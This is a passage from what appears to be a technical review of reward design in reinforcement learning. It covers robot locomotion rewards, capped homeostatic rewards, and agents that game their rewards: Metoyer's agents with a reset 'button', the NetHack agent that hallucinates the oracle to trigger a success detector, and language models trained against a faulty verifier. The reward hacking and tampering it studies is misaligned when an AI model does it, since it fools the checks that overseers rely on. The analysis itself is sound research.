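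Slow commands are common in training. *Visual CPG-RL* (Bellegarda, Shafiee and Ijspeert, 2022) trains a Go1 to walk among boxes with the same kernel width, commands of up to 0.6 m/s forward or backward, and a smaller range of sideways speeds. If the commands are spread evenly over their ranges, a motionless robot collects 68% of the maximum tracking reward on average. The robots walked anyway, so a large reward for standing still doesn't make the failure inevitable, but it does reduce what a robot can gain by risking movement.

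### Narrow and wide kernels

The obvious remedy is a narrower kernel, which pays less for standing still. But it is also flatter at large errors, which is where a beginner starts. The next table shows both effects for a single velocity kernel:

| σ² | Standing still, command 1 m/s | Standing still, command 0.3 m/s | Gain from 0 to 0.1 m/s, command 1 m/s | Gain from 0.9 to 1 m/s, command 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
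| 0.04 | almost 0 | 0.11 | almost 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.70 | 0.021 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.077 | 0.010 |

At σ² = 0.04, a policy early in training receives about two billionths of the full reward for its first small movement forward. At σ² = 1, that movement receives a useful reward, but correcting the last 0.1 m/s of error adds little.

No width avoids this trade-off. For a commanded speed c, the slope of the kernel at a standstill is

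$$\frac{2c}{\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{c^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is largest when σ = c. At that width, standing still earns exp(−1), or 37% of the full reward. The setting that gives a stationary robot the strongest push to start moving therefore also pays it more than a third of the reward for staying put. And since the best width depends on the command, a fixed width can't suit both 0.3 and 1 m/s.

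In *AURA*, Zhu, Tanaka and Hong (2025) used language models to write the rewards for a humanoid 0.6 metres tall. Two of the resulting reward files use velocity kernels with widths of 0.09 and 0.20. The paper's formula divides by 2σ² instead of σ², so these widths correspond to σ² = 0.016 and 0.08 in the notation used here. At a commanded speed of 0.18 m/s, the speed at which the real robot walked, standing still would earn 14% of the velocity reward under the narrower kernel and 67% under the wider one. According to a comment in the narrower-kernel file, the tighter width "enforces true walking/stepping", but a language model wrote that comment to justify its choice, and no experiment varied the width alone. The system that produced the wider-kernel file scored better in the final evaluation, but this isn't evidence for wide kernels, because the two files also differ in tracking weight, penalties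 and disturbances, and only the wider-kernel file includes a constant reward of 1 per step.

The evaluation has a similar weakness. Zhu and colleagues score tracking with another kernel, average it over 3,000 steps, and count every step after a fall as zero. If commands are spread evenly over the training range of ±0.5 m/s, a robot that never moves scores about 0.25. A robot that tracks perfectly until it falls after 750 steps gets the same score. Their separate score for the time the feet spend in the air helps distinguish the two.

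One way around the trade-off is to use two kernels. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, train a Go1 to run to a goal position without hitting obstacles, and reward closeness to the goal with

$$\frac{1}{1+(e/\sigma)^2}$$

where e is now a distance. This function falls off much more slowly than an exponential. At 5 metres from the goal with σ = 2 metres, it gives 0.14, whereas the exponential kernel would give 0.002. A second copy with σ = 0.5 metres rewards precision near the goal. Moving from half a metre away to the goal itself raises the wide term only from 0.94 to 1, but raises the narrow one from 0.5 to 1.

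### The time step and the termination penalty

Comparing the survival and tracking terms requires knowing the units of their weights. Many training programs multiply each weight by the length of a time step, so that changing the control frequency doesn't change the reward per second. For example, Bellegarda and colleagues list a forward-speed weight of 3dt, with dt = 0.01 seconds, so perfect forward tracking earns 0.03 per step.

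Sabatini and colleagues list a termination penalty of −200 and tracking weights of 1 without mentioning the time step. They train in Isaac Lab, a simulation framework whose reward manager normally multiplies every weight by the time step, including the termination weight. At 0.02 seconds per step, the penalty becomes −4 and each tracking weight becomes 0.02. The ratio is unchanged, so a fall by the H1 still cancels the reward from 100 steps of perfect tracking. If the code scaled only the tracking terms, the −200 penalty would cancel the reward from 5,000 such steps, or 100 seconds.

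Scaling reward terms by the time step makes a one-off penalty depend on the step length. Halving the time step leaves the tracking reward per second unchanged, because the robot collects it at twice as many steps, but it halves the penalty for a fall, which happens only once. The −200 penalty would then offset one second of perfect tracking instead of two.

### When standing still is best

With the units settled, it is possible to calculate how reliably the H1 must walk before walking beats standing. Suppose it tracks perfectly between falls, never falls while standing, and has a discount factor of 0.99. Considering only the tracking terms and the termination penalty, walking is better if the average time between falls is longer than this:

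| Straight-ahead command | No termination penalty | Penalty of −200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 2.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| 0.3 m/s | 11 seconds | 24 seconds |

A trained humanoid on easy ground should be able to walk for 24 seconds without falling, so standing still is probably not the best policy there. One early in training on rough ground will not last that long. The termination penalty makes the requirement two to three times as strict. The H1's other reward terms shift these figures in both directions, since the reward for time with a foot in the air favours walking and the smoothness penalties favour standing.

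*Light-Loco-Parkour* reports that a humanoid trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tended to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. With the exponential tracking reward alone, it never crossed. The reward table shows why halting was attractive. An upright robot with no turning error earns 3.1 per step regardless of its forward speed, and the forward-speed reward can raise the total for these terms to at most 5.1.

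The halting could be a learner failure or an optimum failure. The finished system crossed simulated stepping stones in 99.9% of trials. If it crossed them near the commanded speed, crossing would score higher than halting even under the original reward, and the policy fell too often early in training to discover this. But if the stones can only be crossed slowly, the tracking kernel gives little reward for a careful crossing, and even a small risk of falling can make halting the best policy.

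Survival can also override tracking by design. Bellegarda and colleagues end the episode if the robot's body or thigh touches anything, so the robot has to disobey commands that would lead it into a box. They weight forward speed four times as heavily as sideways speed and six times as heavily as turning, to encourage the robot to turn away from an obstacle while still moving forward. With a command of 0.6 m/s straight ahead, halting earns a reward of 1.96 per second, and walking on while turning at 0.8 radians per second earns 3.79. But at a command of 0.2 m/s, halting earns 3.81, slightly more than turning. The robot then has to learn to turn for the higher reward it will get once it can walk freely. The unequal weights are a sensible design choice, but the paper's experiments test memory, sensor delays and the coupling between the legs, not the weights.

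### When falling at once is best

Now suppose that the penalties for effort, jerky movement and bad posture outweigh the tracking reward, so that the robot averages −0.1 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, carrying on forever is worth −0.1/0.01 = −10. Falling at once costs only the termination penalty, so it pays whenever that penalty is smaller than 10. In general, with an average loss of c per step and a termination penalty P, falling immediately beats carrying on when

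$$P < \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With the H1's termination penalty of 200, falling gives a higher return than continuing only if the average reward per step is below −2 under PPO's discount factor of 0.99, or below −6 under soft actor-critic's 0.97. The four-legged robots in Sabatini and colleagues' tables have no termination penalty, so falling becomes the better option as soon as the expected return from continuing drops below zero.

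Standing still earns a four-legged robot a lot of tracking reward, which gives it some protection against learning to fall on purpose. When the command is to go straight, a robot that can stand gets 0.75 per step for not turning, and this can cover its penalties. The generous kernel that produces this reward also discourages walking.

A survival bonus has the same double effect. Suppose standing earns −0.1 per step and a clumsy gait earns 0.2, with a 2% chance of falling at each step and no termination penalty. Adding a survival bonus changes the returns as follows:

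| Survival bonus per step | Fall at once | Stand | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 20 | 16.8 |

With no survival bonus, walking earns the most reward, but a robot that hasn't learned to walk can only stand or fall, and falling earns more than standing. The robot may never stay up long enough to learn to walk, which would be a learner failure. With a bonus of 0.3, standing earns the most reward, which is an optimum failure. Bonuses between 0.1 and about 0.25 avoid both problems, but this range shifts as the robot's gait improves.

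In *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character*, a survival bonus curbs early falls. Such a bonus can also offset a particular penalty. He and colleagues use one in a recovery policy that takes over when their running robot is about to crash. The policy earns up to 10 per step for tracking velocity and loses half the squared error in turning rate. Turning commands go up to 3 radians per second, so a robot that fails to turn can lose 4.5 per step. The survival bonus of 5 is just enough to cover this loss. It is also less likely to reward idleness than it would be in a walking policy, because the recovery policy often has to brake.

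The incentive to end an episode early also depends on how the learner handles the ending. When a time limit expires, Sabatini and colleagues add an estimate of the rewards the robot would have collected afterward, a step called bootstrapping. *Light-Loco-Parkour* does the same when a robot leaves its patch of terrain. A robot whose expected future reward is negative therefore gains nothing by walking off the edge, as long as the estimate is accurate. Real failures still end the rewards, so the robot can still avoid negative future rewards by falling.

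### Clipping negative rewards at zero

legged_gym, the training code released with Rudin and colleagues' *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), has a simple safeguard. An option called "only positive rewards" replaces any negative total with zero:

$$r = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_i r_i\Big)$$

The code adds any termination penalty after clipping, so falls can still be penalized. According to a comment beside the option, clipping avoids problems with early termination. Since clipping keeps each step's reward from going below zero, continuing never earns less than falling. The comment is an engineering remark and includes no test results.

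Clipping the total reward at zero creates another problem, because it can hide improvements. A robot whose terms add up to −0.5 gets the same reward as one whose terms add up to −5, so improving from −5 to −0.5 brings no immediate gain in reward. With a narrow tracking kernel, clipping can remove the little signal that remains. At σ² = 0.25 and a command of 1 m/s, speeding up from 0 to 0.1 m/s raises the tracking reward from 0.018 to 0.039. If the other terms subtract more than 0.039 at both speeds, both totals are clipped to zero and the robot gets no reward for speeding up.

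Clipping can also change which policy is best, because the reward is no longer a weighted sum. For example, suppose a jerky gait alternates between steps worth −5 and steps worth 1, while a smooth gait earns 0.4 every step. Clipping at zero raises the jerky gait's average from −2 to 0.5, which is higher than the smooth gait's. The robot earns more reward by concentrating its bad behaviour in steps that already score zero.

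### Slack bonuses and stall penalties

*Light-Loco-Parkour* addresses halting with a velocity-slack bonus, which adds 1.5 to the reward at each step when the robot's forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. The paper keeps the exact tracking reward at a weight of 2. Other systems get the robot to move forward by rewarding it for reaching a position, but this robot cannot measure its position in the world.

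The bonus matters most for slow crossings. The paper doesn't give the kernel width, but suppose σ² is 0.25, the discount factor is 0.99 and the command is 1 m/s. Without the bonus, a robot that crosses at 0.4 m/s earns 3.57 per step from the positive terms, compared with 3.14 for halting. At 50 steps per second, crossing is better only if the robot averages more than 14 seconds between falls. With the bonus, crossing earns 5.07 and the requirement drops to about 3 seconds. The bonus can therefore turn an optimum failure into a correct ranking, while still letting the robot slow down to place its feet.

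The bonus starts at the edge of the band, 30% of the commanded speed, which limits how much it helps an untrained robot. A robot moving at 10% of the commanded speed gets no more of the bonus than one standing still, so random exploration has to reach the band before the bonus has any effect. The paper says that tracking alone never produced a crossing, but none of its ablations removes the bonus, so this is an observation from development with no reported success rate. The system does cross difficult terrain, but it also has a curriculum, penalties for unsafe footsteps, and a final round of training that by itself raised success on stepping stones from 34.6% to 99.9%.

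He and colleagues' stall penalty takes away 20 per step only if the robot stands still more than 2 metres from the goal while facing more than 105 degrees away from it. Their reward for running fast applies only when the robot faces within 105 degrees of the goal, so a robot facing the wrong way gets no speed reward until it turns. Because episodes begin with a random heading, about 42% start with the robot facing the wrong way. A robot that stops in front of an obstacle while facing the goal incurs no stall penalty, although it loses the speed reward and, if it never moves on, most of the reward for reaching the goal. He and colleagues describe the term as a penalty for wasting time, which explains its purpose but isn't evidence of its effect.

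A stall penalty and a slack bonus both favor moving over standing still, but they have opposite effects on the incentive to end the episode. Five stalled steps bring the same total penalty as one collision, 100. If a collision also ends the episode, a robot that hasn't learned to turn would do better to crash than to stand still for long. A slack bonus doesn't create this problem because it makes continuing the episode more valuable.

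The clearest measurement of stalling comes from a later stage of *Light-Loco-Parkour*, where the robot has to switch from walking to climbing or vaulting. Without dedicated training on these transitions, it often walked into the obstacle or stepped in place in front of it, and succeeded in 33% of trials. Adding that training raised success to 98%, with 100 trials per setting. The training rewarded the robot for approaching and reaching a point behind the obstacle, and started some episodes on the far side so that the robot would encounter that reward early. It also included new scenes and a reward for natural movement. Removing only the natural-movement reward cut success to 51%, so the rewards for getting past the obstacle don't explain all of the improvement.

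## Does capping a viability reward make it safe?

An alive bonus makes standing still attractive because the agent keeps receiving the bonus. A homeostatic reward is given only for getting closer to a healthy internal state, so an agent already in that state gains nothing by waiting, and its total reward has a fixed upper limit. Some researchers argue that such a limit makes a reward safer to maximise. Metoyer tested this idea by giving agents an easy way to collect a capped reward without doing their task. Nearly all the agents failed the task, although the policy that maximises their reward would have solved it.

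### Reward as relief from need

Keramati and Gutkin's drive combines every need, meaning every gap between an internal variable and its set point, into one number:

$$D(h) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

The reward is the fall in drive. Suppose hunger is the only need and the drive is the square of the agent's distance from its set point (n = 2, m = 1). If the agent starts 0.5 short, a meal that moves the variable by 0.3 gives a reward of 0.21, because the drive falls from 0.25 to 0.04. If the agent starts 0.1 short, the same meal overshoots by 0.2 and gives a reward of −0.03. With n > m > 1, a strong need also lowers the reward for relieving other needs, which matches experiments in which hungry animals lose interest in sex.

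Over an endless run, the discounted rewards add up to

$$G = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

This identity is the core of Keramati and Gutkin's proof that seeking reward and seeking stability are the same thing. It also caps the reward. Because the drive is never negative, no policy can earn more than the starting drive D₀.

The original theory leaves the internal state unchanged when the agent does nothing. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) points out that such an agent can stop acting once it reaches its set point. The paper adds needs that drift continuously, so the agent has to keep eating and resting. Drift doesn't remove the cap, because a growing need subtracts reward and relieving it only restores what was subtracted.

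Two other changes do remove the limit on total reward. The first is to add a bonus T to every meal, which Keramati and Gutkin use to model very tasty food. They show that with a squared drive and meals of size K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), so their simulated agent overeats. If hunger keeps returning, the agent collects T at every meal, and the starting drive alone no longer limits the total reward.

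The cap also fails if the reward depends on an estimate of a meal's effect. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate this effect from taste, which could explain why they seek saccharin although it has no calories. If a sweetener tastes as though it would completely relieve a hunger of 0.5, each sip earns 0.25 while the hunger stays at 0.5. At γ = 0.99, sipping forever earns a discounted total of 25. The cap therefore holds only if the reward depends on the actual change in the recorded need.

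Keramati and Gutkin also simulated whether an agent that starts with no knowledge of its needs would enter a fatal state while learning. An agent that started 30 units from its set point never went more than 40 units away in a million steps. Among 100,000 agents observed for 1,500 steps each, the greatest distance reached was 61 units. But each action moved the agent by only one unit, and the agent could always reverse it. An agent that can do irreversible damage in a single step would not have this protection.

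### The case for bounded objectives

Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that an agent with a bounded objective, such as getting enough food, has no reason to go to extremes, whereas an agent that wants as much food as possible always gains from taking more. Pihlakas concludes that bounded objectives arguably weaken Goodhart effects. The argument goes back at least to 2017. Blog posts from that year and 2018, condensed in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposed homeostatic goals as a way to make AI less dangerous and easier to interrupt.

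Pihlakas also argues that when an agent has several needs, meeting one doesn't make up for neglecting another, as food doesn't make up for a lack of water. The penalty should therefore grow faster the further any one variable moves outside its range. The agent can then accept a small deviation in exchange for a gain elsewhere, but a large deviation outweighs almost any gain. For goals without a natural limit, such as collecting coins, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, and expects the two together to rule out specification gaming in the benchmark environments.

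Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, a review of how AI systems could monitor and regulate their own internal state, suggests a reward of the form

$$r = r^{\text{task}} - \lambda\,c_H(v)$$

where c_H measures how far the internal variables v are outside their healthy ranges. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent task success from compensating for internal breakdown. The formula doesn't guarantee that, because it is still a weighted sum. If the largest possible cost is 2 per step after weighting, a task reward of 3 per step outweighs it.

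Penalizing the level of a need also has a much stronger effect than rewarding its relief. In Keramati and Gutkin's identity, the drive at each step is weighted by 1 − γ. A full penalty at every step is 100 times stronger at γ = 0.99, and because it only subtracts reward, it can bring back the incentive to end an episode early.

Pihlakas tested standard learning algorithms on small grid worlds with 25 usable squares. Each algorithm trained for about a million steps with three different networks. The table shows the best average score among the three, on maps that differed from the training maps:

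| Agent | Unlimited food | Food within a range | Food and drink within ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| PPO | 9.46 | −92.28 | −184.48 |
| A2C | 0.62 | −92.29 | −184.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

DQN scored almost perfectly when more food was always better, but did no better than random when it had to keep food within a range. Training and testing on the same map helped a little, but the best score was still −72.91. GPT-4o-mini is a small language model from 2024 and was tested only once per environment, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

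The failures probably came from neither eating nor drinking, rather than from greed. GPT-4o-mini's penalty with two needs is exactly twice its penalty with one, and several A2C agents got the same two scores when they trained and tested on one map. An agent can't eat and drink at the same time, so equal penalties for both needs suggest that it did neither. The hand-written rules scored well, so if the agents trained on the same score, this was a learner failure, because they missed a good policy that the reward favoured.

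### Three needs and a reset action

Metoyer studied two MiniGrid tasks. DoorKey has the key, door and goal described earlier, with a limit of 640 steps. In KeyCorridor the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent has three needs, each between 0 and 1:

- Explore falls by 0.1 when the agent sees a view that is new in that episode.
- Grasp falls by 1 when the agent picks something up (in KeyCorridor, only the key counts).
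- Open falls by 1 when the agent changes a door's state (in KeyCorridor, only when it opens the locked door).

All three start at 0.5 and grow by g per step. Writing s for the size of the relief and e for whether the event happened, each need k follows

$$h_{k,t+1} = \text{clip}\big(h_{k,t} + g - s_k e_{k,t},\ 0,\ 1\big), \qquad D(h)=\sum_k h_k^2$$

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. The satiation reward is the fall in D, and the agent trains on the task reward plus the satiation reward, both at a weight of 1.

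The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. If growth is negligible, the first new view earns 0.09 and the first pick-up earns 0.25. In some of the experiments, an otherwise useless action called "done" sets all three needs to zero. Taking it on the first step earns all 0.75. This form of reward tampering resembles the channel button on the noisy television, except that its total reward is capped.

To prove the cap, write out the discounted rewards of an episode with T steps:

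$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Every drive between the first and the last appears twice, once subtracted and once added back with an extra factor of γ. What remains is

$$G = 0.75 - \gamma^{T-1}D_T - (1-\gamma)\big(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\big)$$

Neither subtracted term can be negative, so G is at most 0.75. The proof still holds with the reset action, which only sets the next drive to zero. Farming and tampering therefore can't raise the satiation return above 0.75.

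Like Keramati and Gutkin's reward, the satiation reward is close to potential-based shaping. A shaping reward with potential −D, set to zero at the end of the episode, would add up to exactly 0.75 for every policy. Satiation differs by two penalties, one for needs that go unrelieved and one for needs left over at the end. With all three needs at 1, the drive D is 3, so the lowest possible return is −2.25.

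The final penalty equals the total the agent would incur if its needs stayed at that level forever. The agent therefore can't avoid the penalty for a persistent need by ending the episode, the way the robots could avoid theirs by falling. Ending early benefits the agent only if its needs would otherwise have grown.

### Agents with the reset action failed the task

Metoyer trained agents with PPO for two million steps, using 20 random seeds per setting. A run counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training. Some settings used advantage normalisation, a common step in PPO that rescales advantages to a standard size within each small batch of experience. An action's advantage is an estimate of how much better it turned out than expected.

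| Task and need growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without reset action | Solved with reset action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, agents solved 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. With normalisation on, agents trained on the task reward alone solved 11 of 20 runs. Adding the satiation reward at the slower growth rate raised this to 20, but adding the reset action as well cut it to 1, so a satisfaction signal that the agent could fill by itself was worse than no signal. With normalisation off, agents trained on the task reward alone solved no runs, so that setting can't show whether the signal was worse than none.

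The agents' choices were close to random, and they did not constantly press the button, although Metoyer calls the behaviour wireheading. Median policy entropy in the four DoorKey settings was between 1.84 and 1.94, close to the 1.946 of a policy that picks uniformly among the seven actions. At a growth rate of 1/160, the agents pressed the button on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected from random choice. At 1/40, they pressed it on 19% to 27% of steps. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%.

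Metoyer's own, more cautious summary is that PPO fails to learn the task, its policy stays diffuse, and its rate of pressing adjusts to how fast the needs grow. The evidence comes from one learning algorithm, in essentially one configuration, on two small tasks. A bug in the training code also caused door events to be ignored during the agents' first episodes, and the effect of this is unknown.

### Solving still earned more

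An episode that doesn't solve the task earns no task reward, so its total reward is at most 0.75. If some way of solving a layout earns more than that, every optimal policy for the layout solves it.

After the experiments had finished, Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task by searching for the shortest solution to each layout and replaying it in the real environment to measure its return. At the two growth rates with a reset action, the shortest path earned more than the cap on every DoorKey layout. Its lowest return was 1.42 at a growth rate of 1/160 and 1.19 at 1/40. Pressing reset at the start, and sometimes again just before the goal, raised the lowest return to at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.69 to 0.72 on the same layouts, less than half as much as the paths with resets.

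The best policy does use the reset action, but only once or twice before walking to the goal. At the fastest growth rate tested, 1/20, walking straight to the goal in DoorKey failed to beat the cap on 35 of 200 layouts because the needs grew too much on the way. Dropping the key and picking it up again once on the way raised the return above the cap on all of them, so a little farming can be part of a good solution.

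The search had a full view of each layout, whereas the agent sees only a 7 × 7 area, so the search doesn't show whether the best policy with a limited view would also solve the task. The runs without the reset action suggest that it would. At 1/160 with normalisation on, those agents had the same limited view, solved all 20 runs and took about 20 steps per solved episode. Reaching the goal after 20 steps is worth about 0.80 after discounting, which is already above the cap before any satiation is added. Agents with the reset action could have behaved the same way by not using it.

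The cap removed the incentive to abandon the task, as expected from Pihlakas's argument, but the agent trained with PPO abandoned it anyway, so the failure came from the learning algorithm.

### A price on each press

Metoyer then charged the agent for every press, in DoorKey at a growth rate of 1/160 with normalisation on:

| Price per press | Solved | Median share of steps spent pressing | Runs with at least one press per episode |
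|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 20 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 19 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 7 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 0 of 20 |

Agents learned the task again once the penalty for each reset was somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, though at 0.1 they learned it more slowly than agents without a reset action. Metoyer calculated that in a simplified grid without the explore need, the best policy stops resetting at a penalty of 0.0114. That threshold may be too low for the real task, because the first reset there relieves three needs instead of two.

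Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 per press would not be enough and that about 3 of 20 runs would solve the task. An agent that acts at random presses on one step in seven. By a rough calculation, this lowers its discounted return by about 0.14 with a penalty of 0.01 and by about 1.43 with a penalty of 0.1. The agent can therefore still keep most of the 0.75 at the lower penalty, but it loses more than it can gain at the higher one.

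That calculation fits Metoyer's untested explanation of the failure. An agent that presses at random keeps its needs low and already collects most of the satiation reward the cap allows, so it has little left to gain. The trained agents, which were nearly random, collected 93% to 96% of that maximum. The main thing an agent can still learn from the satiation reward is when to press. The agent also rarely reaches the goal, and normalisation may let the frequent small rewards from pressing set the scale against which PPO weighs that rare success.

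The training logs support part of this. In the DoorKey runs with a reset action, half of the agents had reached the goal by about step 27,000, but few learned to reach it reliably. Of the 77 runs where the agent found the goal but ended in failure, only 7 showed partial learning followed by a decline. So the agents mostly failed to learn the task, rather than learning it and then preferring the button.

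The role of normalisation is harder to establish, because without it PPO couldn't learn DoorKey from the task reward alone. Metoyer also did not vary the strength of PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards random choices. The failed policies were nearly random, so a weaker bonus might have changed the result.

### Farming without a reset action

The cap also failed to prevent farming, in which DoorKey agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve their grasp need. Without a reset action and with normalisation on, farming became more common as needs grew faster:

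| Growth per step | Runs that ended in farming |
|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20, in each of two rounds |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |

An agent gains nothing by farming under this reward. During each cycle, the growing need subtracts exactly as much as the next pick-up adds back, while the other two needs fill up. At a growth rate of 1/20, farming agents had an average discounted return of −0.94, and their best failed episode returned −0.54. Solving returned at least 0.97 on every layout, so this is also a failure of the learner.

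With normalisation off, no satiation agent farmed in any run, including 60 runs at 1/40 with three different reward weights. An uncapped constant bonus for every event, also with normalisation off, produced farming in all 20 runs. Those agents picked up the key about 297 times per episode and collected about 77 in bonuses, compared with at most 1 from the task.

Turning normalisation off doesn't fix the problem in general, because it didn't help agents with the reset action and it stopped PPO from learning DoorKey on the task reward alone. In KeyCorridor, agents repeatedly picked up the key early in training, but nearly all stopped doing so, and every run solved the task.

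Metoyer tried to predict farming with a formula for how much drive a drop-and-regrab cycle saves. By this formula, lowering the discount factor to 0.95 should have left at most 2 of 10 runs farming, but 7 still farmed. Metoyer also hypothesized that agents become stuck because they start farming before they find the goal. Starting some early episodes in the goal room should have helped, but 10 of 20 runs still ended in farming, compared with 9 of 20 without the change. Of the 23 hypotheses that Metoyer wrote down before the relevant experiments, 9 failed. The paper reports all of them, but the only evidence for when the predictions were written is Metoyer's own account.

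### Relief as an exploration signal

Before the reset action was added, most of satiation's apparent benefit to exploration came from the rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which lead the agent through the task step by step. Time pressure from growing needs seems to have contributed little, since agents whose needs never grew solved DoorKey about as fast as agents whose needs grew at 1/160.

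Metoyer then removed the grasp and open needs and compared the explore need with a novelty bonus of 1/√N, where N was reset each episode. The novelty bonus solved 17 of 20 runs, while the explore need solved 11 at a growth rate of 1/640 and none at 1/160. On a larger 16 × 16 grid, the novelty bonus solved 8 runs, and the explore need solved 6 at 1/640 and none at 1/160. The difference between 8 and 6 could easily be chance.

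## Can terms that work alone fail together?

Metoyer's agents could learn their task until the reset action gave them an easier source of reward. An extra reward can also cause trouble in the opposite way, by making an agent more capable. The skills it learns from one term let it exploit a flaw in another that it would otherwise have been too weak to reach. In the clearest example, from 2023, an agent that had to find a character called the oracle in the video game NetHack learned to hallucinate the oracle instead.

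### The NetHack oracle

In NetHack, the oracle lives more than five levels down in one particular branch of a randomly generated dungeon, so an agent rewarded only for finding it has almost nothing to learn from. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) added an exploration term based on a language model's knowledge of the game.

NetHack displays short messages such as "The door opens." The researchers gave 500,000 pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model of that time, and asked which message in each pair was the better sign of progress. They then trained a small network to predict the answers. Its score for a message m became the intrinsic reward:

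$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} \text{score}(m)/N(m)^3 & \text{if score}(m) \ge \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, and ε is the median score, so the lower half of messages get no reward. The second time "The door opens." appears, the reward is an eighth of what it was the first time, and repeating the message forever would add only about 20% to the first reward. Without this division, agents playing for game score got stuck in endless loops, seeking items they had no action to use.

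The agent trained on 0.1 times the intrinsic reward plus 10 times the task reward. Finding the oracle gave a task reward of 50, so it was worth 500 after weighting, while a new message was usually worth a few tenths at most.

Agents trained on this sum succeeded in about 30% of episodes, on a task where nobody had reported meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But they almost never left the first level. A successful agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a hallucinogenic monster, which it killed and ate. The agent began to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like other characters. Then it found another monster and did not attack it. If the agent survived the encounter and the hallucination lasted, the monster eventually looked like the oracle, and the environment's code recorded a success. This counts as reward tampering, because the agent changed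 the input to that code instead of going to the oracle.

### What the second reward added

Klissarov and colleagues named the phenomenon "misalignment by composition". They define it as misaligned behaviour that emerges when an agent optimises several rewards together, but not when it optimises any one of them alone. The agent trained on the task reward alone did not find the trick. Agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone played much as people do, killing monsters, gaining experience and staying alive longer.

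However, the task reward was already flawed before anyone added a second term. Its detector accepted a hallucinated oracle, so hallucinating earned the full reward of 50. The agent trained on the task reward alone did not exploit this only because it made no meaningful progress, so the learner's failure hid the flaw in the reward. Other NetHack rewards also encourage unwanted behaviour by themselves. Agents trained only on the game's score killed their pet in 99.4% of episodes, since doing so earns points, whereas agents trained only on the intrinsic reward killed it in 33.4%.

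Adding the intrinsic reward made the agent skilled enough to reach the exploit, because surviving for thousands of turns takes fighting skills, which the agent learns from that reward. The intrinsic reward probably also helped with specific steps, since the messages it scored highest include kills and prompts asking whether to eat a corpse. At the last step, the agent had to give up some intrinsic reward by sparing a monster, but the 500 points of task reward easily outweighed that.

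The invented robot failed for a different reason. Its two extra terms changed the best policy only in combination, so removing either one would have repaired its reward. In NetHack, removing the intrinsic term would leave the faulty detector in place, and a skilled enough agent could still exploit it.

Results with a corrected detector support this reading. Klissarov and colleagues changed the task so that finding the oracle counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents trained on the same two rewards still solved the task as intended, though less often than before.

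They also tried a reworded prompt for Llama 2. The new prompt meant nearly the same as the original, but it called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked for a comment on uncertainty. With the flawed detector still in place, the resulting agent went down into the dungeon to look for the real oracle. But the choice of prompt made no significant difference to the game's score.

The rewording probably affected which solution training found more than it affected which solution was best. Suppose one route collects 100 more new messages than the other, worth 0.2 each. That adds 20 points, but a chance of finding the oracle that is four percentage points lower would cancel the gain (ignoring discounting). The designer can't rely on such luck, since there is nothing about the second prompt to suggest it would be safer.

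A flawed reward can fail without a second term if the learner can already exploit the flaw. A direct test would train an agent on the intrinsic reward first and then on the task reward alone. If the agent learned to hallucinate, the skills from the first stage would be enough to cause the failure without adding the rewards together. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar result in language models. The starting models could already produce wrong answers that a faulty checker accepted, and training used the checker's verdict as the reward. In one set of runs, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and all five runs showed the same pattern.

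There is another way an intrinsic reward like this could have failed. It mostly pays for means, such as opening a door, and not for the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slightly confusing the two can cause severe misalignment. In its example, the agent earns 0 in a starting state, −1 in an intermediate state and M in a goal state. The best policy passes through the intermediate state and averages

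$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

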